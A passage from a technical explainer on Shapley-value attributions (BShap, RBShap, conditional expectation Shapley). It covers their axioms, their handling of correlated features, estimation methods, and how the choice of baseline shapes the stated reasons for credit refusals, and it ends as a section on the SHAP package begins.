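| Difference | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Applying BShap directly gives the same result. The lower income subtracts 2 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 3. The extra year adds 3 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 2.

The economists Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that, under some technical conditions, the Shapley–Shubik method is the only cost-sharing method that satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, ASI, demand monotonicity and symmetry. Shapley–Shubik is BShap with a baseline of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi cite this result as Theorem 4.2 and combine it with the reduction to show that BShap is the only method that satisfies these axioms for all attribution problems (Corollary 4.3).

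Sundararajan and Najmi leave efficiency off the list of axioms in their corollary, but the uniqueness result doesn't hold without it. A method that halves every Baseline Shapley (BShap) attribution satisfies the other five axioms, and so does one that gives every feature an attribution of zero.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a more serious problem with the reduction. The cost-sharing theorems assume that no one's share of the cost is negative, but an attribution method can satisfy linearity and ASI and still give negative shares in a cost-sharing problem. The theorems don't apply to such a method. They criticized the uniqueness result for IG, but Corollary 4.3 depends on the same reduction.

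Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the IG result by adding non-decreasing positivity to the axioms. The same addition should close this gap for BShap, which satisfies the axiom because its marginal contributions are all zero or positive when the function is non-decreasing. It may be enough to make the weaker assumption that a feature gets zero attribution whenever its value equals the baseline's. Demand monotonicity then keeps the attribution from becoming negative as the value rises.

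### What the BShap theorem leaves open

Even with this repair, the theorem takes the baseline as given. The loan applicant's income gets anything from 0 to 60 points, depending on the baseline the user picks, and the theorem supports all of these attributions equally. Sundararajan and Najmi's objection to Theorem 1 therefore applies to their own result, though less severely, because the user has to choose one input instead of a rule for every subset of features, and one input is easier to inspect and argue about. The theorem also doesn't show that CES is wrong, because CES uses a distribution in place of a baseline and so isn't among the methods the theorem compares.

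*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes a broader limitation. Uniqueness theorems in cost-sharing concern a method's behaviour on all cost functions, but someone explaining a model already knows which function they have. IG's cost-sharing counterpart satisfies the axioms behind Shapley–Shubik when marginal costs are increasing, as they are for (x₁ + x₂)³. With a baseline of zero and the explicand (2, 1), BShap attributes 17 to x₁ and 10 to x₂, while IG attributes 18 and 9. IG's violation of demand monotonicity on the bicycle function is a weak reason to reject its answer here.

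The theorem also covers only BShap with a single baseline. It determines each of the attributions that RBShap averages, but it doesn't justify averaging them instead of reporting them separately. Averaging preserves dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, but symmetry can fail, and so can a further property, strong monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi present examples of both failures for CES. The features in these examples are independent, so RBShap gives the same attributions as CES and the failures apply to it too.

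In the symmetry example, the function is x + y, and each feature is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x and q for y. For the explicand (2, 2), the attributions are 1 − p for x and 1 − q for y. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, x gets 0.1 and y gets 0.9, although the model treats the features identically and both equal 2. Whether this is a fault depends on what the attributions are meant to explain. A 2 is common for x and rare for y, so y does more to distinguish this input from the background. For methods that use a distribution of baselines, Lundstrom and colleagues require equal attributions only if swapping the two features also leaves the distribution unchanged. Here, swapping them changes the distribution because p and q differ.

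Strong monotonicity compares two models whose outputs never fall as a feature increases. If the second model is at least as steep in that feature everywhere, the size of the feature's attribution must be at least as large in the second model. Sundararajan and Najmi compare √x + y with x + y, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 and is independent of y. The second function is steeper in x throughout this range. For an explicand with x = 2, the attributions of x are:

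| Baseline's value of x | √x + y | x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.318 | −1 |
| Average (RBShap) | 0.032 | 0 |

With any single baseline, x's attribution is at least as large in magnitude for the steeper model. But x = 2 is above one baseline and below another, so its attributions have opposite signs. They cancel completely for x + y but only partly for √x + y.

Under Lundberg and Lee's consistency property, a feature can still have a smaller SHAP value in a model that depends on it more strongly. The property compares the feature's marginal contributions to the set function, which are already averaged over the baselines. Here, x's contribution falls from 0.032 in the first model to 0 in the second, so consistency doesn't require its attribution to stay the same or rise.

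## Handling correlated features

RBShap and CES give the same attributions when features are independent, so the choice between them matters only when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in real data. The dispute is over features like the postcode in the loan example, which the model ignores but which is correlated with something the model uses. CES gives such a feature credit and RBShap doesn't. Critics of each method can point to cases where its attributions look absurd.

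### The case against CES

Sundararajan and Najmi studied CES on training data, using the row-deleting procedure from the loan example. Deleted rows never return within an order, and with continuous features the set of remaining rows shrinks very fast.

Suppose that no other patient shares the explicand's exact value for any feature, such as body mass index or blood pressure. Conditioning on whichever feature comes first then removes every row except the explicand's. The average prediction becomes the explicand's prediction, so the first feature gets credit for the whole difference and the others get none. Every feature comes first equally often, so they all end up with the same credit, regardless of how the model uses them.

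In the diabetes study, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted their linear model with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The fitted model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. For 20 explicands, BShap gave zero credit to the seven unused features, while CES gave them non-zero credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes every value unique, which makes all ten CES attributions equal. A patient whose predicted progression is 50 points above average would then get 5 points for each feature, including the seven that the model does not use.

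One remedy is to count two values as equal if they are close enough. Sundararajan and Najmi tried thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, but the attributions changed with the threshold, and they had no good reason to prefer either. This is a serious practical problem, but more with estimation than with CES itself. CES is defined in terms of a distribution, and counting exact matches among 442 patients is a poor way to estimate the distribution of a continuous feature.

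The problem in their other examples would remain with any amount of data. In one, the model outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly all rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a very few are (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output for (5, 5) is 25. Learning that x is 5 identifies the rare row just as surely as learning that y is 5, so CES splits the difference of 22.5 equally and attributes 11.25 to x, even though the model ignores it.

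CES can also make a feature's credit fall when the feature's value and the model's output both rise. Take the model 100x + y and a dataset with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average output is 67.33. The credits for y are:

| Explicand (x, y) | Output | CES credit for y | RBShap credit for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 16.08 | −0.67 |
| (1, 1) | 101 | −7.92 | 0.33 |

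In this dataset, y is 0 only when x is 1. Learning that y is 0 therefore reveals that x is 1, which adds 100 points to the output, and the expected output rises from 67.33 to 100. Learning that y is 1 leaves x uncertain, and the expected output falls to 51. Nearly all of y's credit comes from what it reveals about x. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of demand monotonicity and warn that a reader could conclude that raising y lowers the output.

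They also claim that CES violates linearity, but their example doesn't support this. It adds a second model, which outputs x, to the model that outputs y². They explain each model using only the feature it reads, so y gets 22.5 for the first model and nothing for the second. They explain the sum, y² + x, using both features, and y gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. The list of players has changed between the calculations, however. With both features as players throughout, the credits are:

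| Model | Credit for x | Credit for y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 11.25 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| x | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| y² + x | 13.25 | 13.25 | 26.5 |

The two models' credits now add up to the credits for their sum, as they must for any two models. Averaging is linear, so the CES set functions of two models add up to the set function of their sum, and the Shapley value preserves this addition. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for two small decision trees fitted to the diabetes data. The cause is presumably the same, since a tree of depth two can use at most three of the ten features.

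The example does reveal a weakness of CES, because its attributions depend on which features someone chooses to list. Adding the unused x to the explanation of y² halves y's credit, from 22.5 to 11.25. Under RBShap, adding an unused feature doesn't change the other features' attributions. Chen and colleagues observed this effect of CES in records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the explanation, CES gave it credit and the importance of the other features fell. They saw this as a possible way to detect when a model depends on an excluded sensitive feature through other features that correlate with it.

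### Inputs that never occur

RBShap avoids these problems by overwriting some features and leaving the rest alone, but this produces inputs like the high earner in a cheap district. Training does not constrain a model's output on such inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Keeping some pixels of one digit and filling in the rest from another produces a picture that resembles no digit, and RBShap relies on the model's output for thousands of such pictures. The "data manifold" is the region where real inputs lie. The paper calls CES "on-manifold" because it averages only over that region, and RBShap "off-manifold".

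CES gives the same attributions to two models that agree on every real input, but RBShap may not if they disagree on the invented ones. If the bank rewrote its loan model to use postcode instead of income, every applicant's score would stay the same, yet RBShap would move all of income's 27.5 points to postcode. A company could exploit this to hide its model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

Frye and colleagues tested the idea on US census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the recorded sex changed. The adjusted network was just as accurate as the original and made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. RBShap's average credit for sex over the dataset was zero for the adjusted network, while CES's explanations of the two networks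 were similar.

Frye and colleagues argue that RBShap missed a bias that was still there. RBShap's zero for sex is correct in one sense, because changing the sex entry alone no longer affects the output. One would also expect a high rate of agreement if the entry had rarely changed a prediction in the first place. CES would give sex credit in either case, as long as sex correlates with features that the network uses. CES can show that the predictions carry information about sex, but not that the network was built to exploit it.

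Their outlier experiment is harder for a supporter of RBShap to dismiss, because the right answer is known. They generated 10,000 rows of 20 features. In a normal row, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden bit, so the values were all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value from the other fifteen. A tree-based outlier detector classified every row correctly. An explanation counted as correct only if it gave the five largest credits to the first five features. RBShap was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. CES was wrong much less often.

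An outlier might have five values near 1 followed by fifteen near 0. Compared with a normal row of zeros, only the first five features differ, so they share all the credit. Compared with a normal row of ones, the other fifteen share it instead. RBShap averages the two results. If the detector treated all features alike, each of the first five would get about a tenth of the total and each of the others about a thirtieth, but noise and irregularities in the detector can easily change that ordering. BShap with the row of zeros as its baseline would give nearly the right answer without any conditioning, so the experiment is as much evidence against averaging over unsuitable baselines as against using invented inputs.

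If a model outputs the true probability of an outcome for every input, its CES set function is the probability of the outcome given only the present features. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey about drug use. They trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the answers, and used the Shapley value to divide the gain in accuracy among the ten answers. The result matched the average CES attributions for the original forest. CES can therefore show which features are predictive without retraining, provided the model is good.

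The choice between CES and RBShap can reverse an explanation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, used a tree-based model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, such as the highest balance over a year. They sorted the features into 12 correlated groups and added up the credits within each group, which removes any disagreement about how to split credit inside a group. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their estimate of CES lowered it most under Kernel SHAP, which computes RBShap. Aas and colleagues trust their own answer more because their method was more accurate in simulations. But they measured accuracy as closeness to exact CES values, which presupposes that CES is the right target.

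### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues considered some attempts to improve SHAP flawed, including the one by Aas and colleagues. If older applicants tend to have higher incomes and smaller debts, learning that an applicant has a high income also makes small debts more likely, so CES mixes the effect of income with the effect of debts. RBShap keeps the two effects separate, as if someone changed one entry on the application form and left the others alone. On this view, the hybrid inputs are acceptable because someone could produce them by editing the form.

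This is a good account of what it means for an input to influence a program. It is less useful for the outlier detector. The aim there is to explain why the program flagged a real row, and the program's response to rows that nobody will submit can distort the explanation. Behaviour on unusual inputs matters more if people may manipulate their entries, or if the correlations in the training data might not last. For example, a bank that expands into a city where high earners live in cheap districts will start to receive applications that once seemed impossible.

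Chen and colleagues concluded that neither method is right in general. They describe RBShap as "true to the model" and CES as "true to the data". The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, where RBShap credits each feature with its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Their example is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1, and the explicand (1, 1, 1). RBShap gives credits of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the CES credits are

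$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, x₂ and x₃ become interchangeable as sources of information, and each gets 2.5 despite their different coefficients.

To illustrate a case where the explanation should reflect the model, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by RBShap or by CES, then replaced up to ten of them, in ranked order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default (the scale on which logistic regression is linear) fell much further with the RBShap ranking than with the CES ranking.

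That result was guaranteed because moving a feature to its mean in a linear model lowers the log odds by exactly the feature's RBShap credit, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment confirms that RBShap describes the model's formula, but it is weaker evidence that RBShap would help applicants. They can't change their age, which is one of the features, and their other features may not change independently.

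"True to the Model or True to the Data?" also tests explanations meant to describe the data, using measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. It simulates a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so the genes that matter are known, and fits a Lasso model to that response. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the gene it keeps may be the wrong one. Ranking the genes by the average size of their CES credits recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by RBShap, at every position in the list. CES can give credit to genes the model doesn't use, which is an advantage here because some of them are the genes the researcher is looking for.

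Elastic Net is a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. RBShap applied to an Elastic Net model found the genes about as well as CES applied to Lasso. Fitting and tuning the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for CES took six hours on a 2018 laptop. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may be better off changing the model than changing the set function.

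RBShap measures how changing the model's inputs would change its output. CES measures how much each fact about the explicand changes the best guess of the output. These are different quantities, so an auditor shouldn't substitute one for the other. An auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses an applicant's postcode should use RBShap, or BShap with a suitable baseline. CES is suitable for finding out whether the postcode helps predict the score, whether or not the model uses it.

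Neither method reveals what causes what in the world. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A breakfast of 100 units raises the reading as much as diabetes does, so a high reading after such a breakfast is weaker evidence of diabetes. When Martin and Haufe used conditional Shapley values to explain the probability of diabetes, large breakfasts received negative credit, which a careless reader might take to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

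Statisticians call this collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in general, but they become related once the glucose reading, which depends on both, is known. Switching to RBShap wouldn't help, because any model that predicts diabetes well from these two features has to lower its estimate after a large breakfast.

Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, which treat the feature receiving credit as observed and the other present features as set by intervention. Setting the glucose reading by hand breaks its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero credit. The method needs a diagram of which variables cause which, and the data alone usually aren't enough to draw one. It also gives up efficiency, so the credits in the breakfast example generally don't add up to the difference between the patient's probability of diabetes and the average.

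### Estimating conditional averages

CES requires an average output for every subset of present features, and the training data rarely contain enough matching rows to estimate it. Aas and colleagues kept Kernel SHAP's way of computing Shapley values but changed how it draws replacements for the absent features. One of their methods assumes that all the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which gives a simple formula for the distribution of the absent features given the present ones. Another uses a Gaussian copula, which keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes the Gaussian form only for the dependence between features.

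A third method makes no such assumption. It gives each training row a weight that depends on D, the row's distance from the explicand on the present features:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The user chooses σ. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the method becomes ordinary Kernel SHAP. If it is very small, only the nearest rows count, which brings back the sparsity problem. Aas and colleagues found that the method works well when few features are present but performs worse than the Gaussian methods when there are more. They therefore also combined the two approaches, using nearby rows for up to three present features and a Gaussian method for more.

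They compared the methods on a tree-based model with ten features whose distributions were skewed and had heavy tails:

| Source of replacement values | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Rows drawn regardless of the present features (Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian distribution | 0.377 |
| Nearby rows | 0.307 |
| Nearby rows, then Gaussian copula | 0.236 |
| Nearby rows, then Gaussian distribution | 0.199 |

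TreeSHAP, a method for tree models that was supposed to account for some of the dependence between features, did no better than Kernel SHAP, with an error of 1.181 compared with 1.182. All of these errors are distances from the exact CES values. Someone who wanted RBShap values would instead read the 1.182 as the difference between RBShap and CES.

The CES set function can also be estimated without replacement values. The average of a quantity is the single guess that minimises the expected squared error, so a regression that predicts the model's output from the present features alone estimates this function. Frye and colleagues trained one neural network to do this for all subsets, marking absent features with a special value. On the drug data, where they could compute the conditional averages from matching rows, the smallest achievable squared error was 0.0436. Their network reached 0.0441,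 compared with 0.0536 for a generative model that produced realistic replacement values and 0.0634 for RBShap's splicing. The network also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative approach, but it has to be retrained for each new model being explained.

Training a separate regression for each subset is usually more accurate than training one for all of them, but eight features already require 254 regressions. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as part of its input and immediately makes predictions for new rows, so it can handle each subset without retraining.

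Olsen and Christensen tested TabPFN in February 2026 on simulated data with eight features and on five real datasets. It was the most accurate method in most cases, and in the others it was only slightly worse than the best method and took a fraction of the time. In the simulation with Gaussian features, methods that assumed a Gaussian or similar distribution were better, but their accuracy dropped notably when the features followed a different distribution. TabPFN makes each conditional average faster to compute, but the number of averages still doubles with every added feature.

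Most of these tools return a number with no indication of how uncertain it is. Aas and colleagues released their methods as shapr, an R package that now includes a wide range of conditional estimators. According to Gnasso's *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (September 2026), neither shapr nor a similar package, xplainfi, provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importance. Gnasso provides such intervals for a feature's importance over a whole dataset, measured by how much knowing the feature reduces the squared error in guessing the model's output. Random error in an estimated average inflates the squared error, so Gnasso splits the sampled replacement values into two halves, computes the error from each half and multiplies the two errors.

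In a test with 500 rows and five features, repeated 100 times, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. The features were independent and Gaussian, which suits the method's default assumption of a Gaussian copula. If the assumed form of dependence is wrong, the interval may centre on the wrong value. The method also doesn't provide intervals for the CES attributions of a single prediction. Those would have to rely on data close to that input, and Gnasso expects them to contain the true value less often than they should in samples of realistic size.

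## Choosing a baseline or a background sample

A bank that has chosen BShap or RBShap must still decide whom to compare the applicant with, a choice Sarpong and Commey phrase as "Compared to what?" This choice determines the total to be divided among the features and which features can get credit.

### Why this score rather than that one?

Merrick and Taly treat the reference as part of the question a person is asking. They draw on cognitive psychology research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with one they consider normal. If a program grades a student's work B+, the student may want to know why it didn't get an A−. The relevant references are then the submissions that did get an A−, and comparing the work with every submission would answer a different question.

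Merrick and Taly call their procedure "formulate, approximate, explain". The user formulates a contrastive question and picks the references it implies, computes BShap attributions against a sample of those references, and then summarises the attributions. One possible summary is the average, which gives RBShap.

They applied this to a model that predicts from five features whether a Lending Club borrower will default. They set a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications and looked at a high-income borrower whom the model would refuse, with a score of 0.28. The credits depend on the comparison group:

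| References | Average score | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

This cutoff rejects most applications, so the borrower's debts, credit score and income look ordinary among them. Compared with accepted applications, all three count against the borrower. Merrick and Taly warn that someone who saw only the first row would wrongly conclude that these features played no part in the refusal. The difference is modest, though, since the two largest credits keep their order and no credit changes by more than 0.03. It would matter most to a lender who wanted to name three or four reasons, because the first row gives only two.

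### Zero, the mean or a real case

The simplest baseline sets every feature to zero. This makes sense when zero means that something is absent, as with missed payments, but less sense for age, since no applicant is zero years old. Zero also depends on the units, since 0 °C and 0 °F are different temperatures. Because BShap satisfies affine scale invariance, a change of units leaves its attributions the same, but only if the user converts the baseline too. Many teams rescale their features to have a mean of zero before training, and a zero baseline in the rescaled data is the mean of the original data.

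Averaging each feature to get a neutral baseline can produce a record that no customer could have. Suppose one customer owes $900 on a credit limit of $1,000, which is 90% of their available credit, and another owes $1,000 on a limit of $10,000, which is 10%. The averages are a debt of $950, a limit of $5,500 and 50% of available credit used. But $950 is only about 17% of $5,500, so these values are inconsistent, and the model's output for them is a poor starting point for an explanation. An actual customer's record would at least be consistent.

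Experiments give little help in choosing between zero and the mean. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley attribution on models for tasks such as credit risk and fraud detection. One test removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model became uncertain. The zero baseline did best, with 0.11 against 0.19 for the mean (lower is better), but the margins of error were ±0.08 and ±0.13. Any such test also has to replace the removed features with something, so its result depends on the replacement values chosen. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight kinds made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

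A typical approved applicant is a better baseline for explaining a refusal, because it matches what the refused person wants to know. But "typical" can be defined in many ways, and a single approved applicant may have unusual feature values that affect the attributions.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Using the whole population as the background avoids choosing one typical case. Common values count for more than rare ones, and the attributions add up to the difference between a case's prediction and the average prediction, which is easy to explain. This makes it a reasonable default when nobody has a more specific question. However, the average can hide large effects in opposite directions.

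Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction that people will rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. Temperature's credit, averaged over the whole dataset, is 47 rentals, while the credit for the hour of the day is only 3. Yet the hour has the largest credit in absolute value in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references. It raises the prediction relative to some references and lowers it relative to others, so these effects nearly cancel in the average and make the hour look unimportant.

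They suggest checking the spread of the individual attributions before relying on the mean, and grouping the references that give similar attributions. They did this for a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The explicand was a well-educated person for whom the model gave a surprisingly low probability, about 0.06. Three of the five features show why the average is misleading:

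| Share of references | Average prediction | Marital status | Education | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.21 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.14 | −0.47 | 0.01 |
| All references | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Education gets almost no credit on average, but it counts in the person's favour in comparisons with 28% of the references and heavily against the person in comparisons with the last group. More than half of the references have predictions close to the person's own, so comparing the person with them explains very little and dilutes the other comparisons in the average. The groups with high predictions are more useful to someone asking why the prediction isn't higher.

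Like over 90% of people in the data, the person has no capital gains. The feature matters only in comparison with the 4.4% of references whose predicted probability is nearly 1. Treating all values as equally likely, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010, has the opposite fault. Almost every reference then has capital gains, and the feature gets a credit of −0.79, nearly the whole difference. The explanation mostly compares the person with kinds of people who are very rare in the data.

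### Explaining a refusal of credit

In the United States, a lender who refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can request the reasons. This duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) traces the duty to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The notice to the applicant lists the "principal reasons" for the decision. These reasons must accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

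Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using BShap to find the reasons a model rejects an applicant for credit. The lender picks a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and BShap divides the difference between the two applicants' predicted risks, measured in log odds, among the model's inputs.

They tested the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers. Their model, a neural network, predicts default from ten features, and they refused anyone whose predicted risk was above 25%. The reference had the 75th percentile of each feature and a predicted risk of 1.6%. Several features were strongly correlated, such as the numbers of credit inquiries over 12 and 24 months, so they also combined the ten features into five groups and replaced each group as a whole. For two refused applicants, the credits were:

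| Feature group | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Overdue payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Use of available credit | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The notices would be easy to write. The lender would tell the first applicant that their credit history is short and that they have applied for credit too often, and the second that they have overdue payments and a short credit history.

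However, the reference is a very safe customer, and the first applicant only narrowly missed approval. The applicant's risk was about 0.22 above the cutoff in log odds, but the attributions divide the whole gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. Most of that gap is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly choose references with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable.

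They also consider using the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference, which would show the smallest changes needed. But the position of the cutoff line is uncertain because it comes from a fitted model. Each applicant would also have a different reference, which could be hard to justify to customers who compared their notices.

### When a shared value gets zero credit

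Overdue payments receive the most credit for the second applicant and none for the first, although the model and the baseline are the same. This is because the first applicant, like the baseline, has no overdue payments. BShap gives zero credit to any feature whose value matches the baseline's, even if that feature is one of the most important in the model.

The zero is the correct answer to the contrastive question, since overdue payments don't distinguish this applicant from the reference. But it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know which features the model uses. Similarly, if the baseline for an image is entirely black, black pixels never get credit, even if they form the object that the model recognises.

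A feature gets no credit if its value is the same in the input and the baseline, but that shared value can still affect the credit given to other features. In the loan example, a baseline applicant with a steady job raised the credit for the loan applicant's income from 50 to 60. RBShap reduces the blind spot for shared values by using many baselines, some of which will differ from the input. The blind spot remains when nearly all the baselines have the same value as the input, as with capital gains.

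Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may learn more from an explanation that covers only what they can change, such as getting a high-school diploma, and leaves out things they can't, such as their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero and the other features share all the credit.

One could give the reference the same length of credit history as Nair and colleagues' first applicant, since people can extend their history only by waiting. The effect of this change is easy to estimate because Nair and colleagues found noticeable interactions only among the balance features and among the features for use of available credit. The reference's risk would rise from 1.6% to about 10%, still low enough for approval. The gap between the applicant and the reference would shrink from 3.24 to about 1.3, and credit inquiries would account for roughly nine-tenths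 of what remains.

This explanation is more useful as advice but less complete as an account of the decision. It leaves out the short credit history, which contributed most to the original gap. If the fixed feature were age, matching the baseline on it could also hide discrimination. A lender that has to state its principal reasons shouldn't rely on a matched baseline alone, though it could offer the advice separately.

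Sundararajan and Najmi admit that choosing a baseline and understanding how it affects the explanation are extra burdens. When no baseline is clearly better, they suggest RBShap. But the user must then choose the distribution of baselines, and in credit decisions that choice can change the reasons a person receives.

### How the reference changes the stated reasons

Regulation B and its official interpretations allow different references. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) report in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the methods these documents describe for selecting reasons include comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and comparing the applicant with everyone who applied. In RBShap, these are two different background samples. The reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but this requirement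 doesn't determine which sample to use.

Sudjianto (one of Nair's co-authors) and Burakov used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of references matters. They fitted a model made of decision trees, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations. For each refused applicant, the references were people who had narrowly passed, either 50 chosen at random or the 50 whom the model's trees treated most like the applicant.

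Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the random references but replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which was known because it had been written for the simulation, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of reference therefore mattered more than the model's errors. The percentages could be quite different for real applicants.

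They chose one applicant to describe in detail because the change was unusually large. The applicant was using 53% of their available revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts) and had a recent account at least 90 days overdue.

| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving credit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Share of references with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
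| Credit for revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Credit for overdue payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Total gap, including other features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the random references used as much of their available credit as the applicant did, so revolving credit explains almost none of the gap. The similar references used much less of theirs, and they had all been overdue at some point, which reduces the share of the gap attributed to overdue payments. A notice based on the random references would give overdue payments as the main reason, and one based on the similar references would give revolving credit, though both would correctly describe the same decision by the same model.

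Choosing references similar to the applicant can make a serious problem look normal, even though it sounds fairer. Everyone in that group had an overdue account and passed anyway, so the explanation attributes less of the refusal to the applicant's own late payments. This is a milder form of the zero-credit problem, caused by selecting references that share the applicant's values. An explanation based on random references from just above the cutoff is easier to defend as an answer to "why was I refused when others passed?"

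Even after the lender has chosen the references, the leading group may not be specific enough for a notice. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the limit, the balance and the share of credit in use as one group, because changing one without the others would create an impossible record. The credit of 1.14 belongs to the whole group, so the lender can't tell from it whether to write that the balance is too high or the limit too low.

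The Shapley axioms don't determine which baseline or background sample to use. They therefore can't support the speculation, which Merrick and Taly mention, that the axioms may make Shapley values the only attribution method compatible with laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

A lender who chose the references after seeing the attributions could therefore control which reasons it gave. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier warnings that such ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. They also concluded that the purpose and rules of the notices justify some of the choices in Nair and colleagues' procedure but leave others open. To guard against abuse, a lender can set a rule for choosing references before any applications arrive, record it with each notice and test how often another defensible rule would change the main reason.

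## Computing attributions with the SHAP package

A lender that has chosen its references can compute the attributions by running the model on hybrids of the applicant and each reference, but the number of hybrids can make this impractical. M features have 2^M subsets, which researchers call coalitions, and the Shapley formula uses the set function's value for all of them. The loan model's three features have 8 coalitions, but 30 features have about 1.07 billion. With 100 background rows, each coalition's value is an average of 100 outputs, so computing one applicant's attributions would take about 30 hours with a model that scores a million rows a second.

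For linear models and decision trees, the SHAP package uses the model's structure to avoid evaluating each coalition separately. For other models, it can evaluate a sample of the coalitions, or group features so that there are fewer coalitions. Sampling only makes the result less precise, but grouping and some default settings change which quantity the package computes.

### Explainers, maskers and explanations

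Users normally start with `shap.Explainer`, which takes a model and a masker:

```python
explainer = shap.Explainer(score, background)
explanation = explainer(applicants)
```

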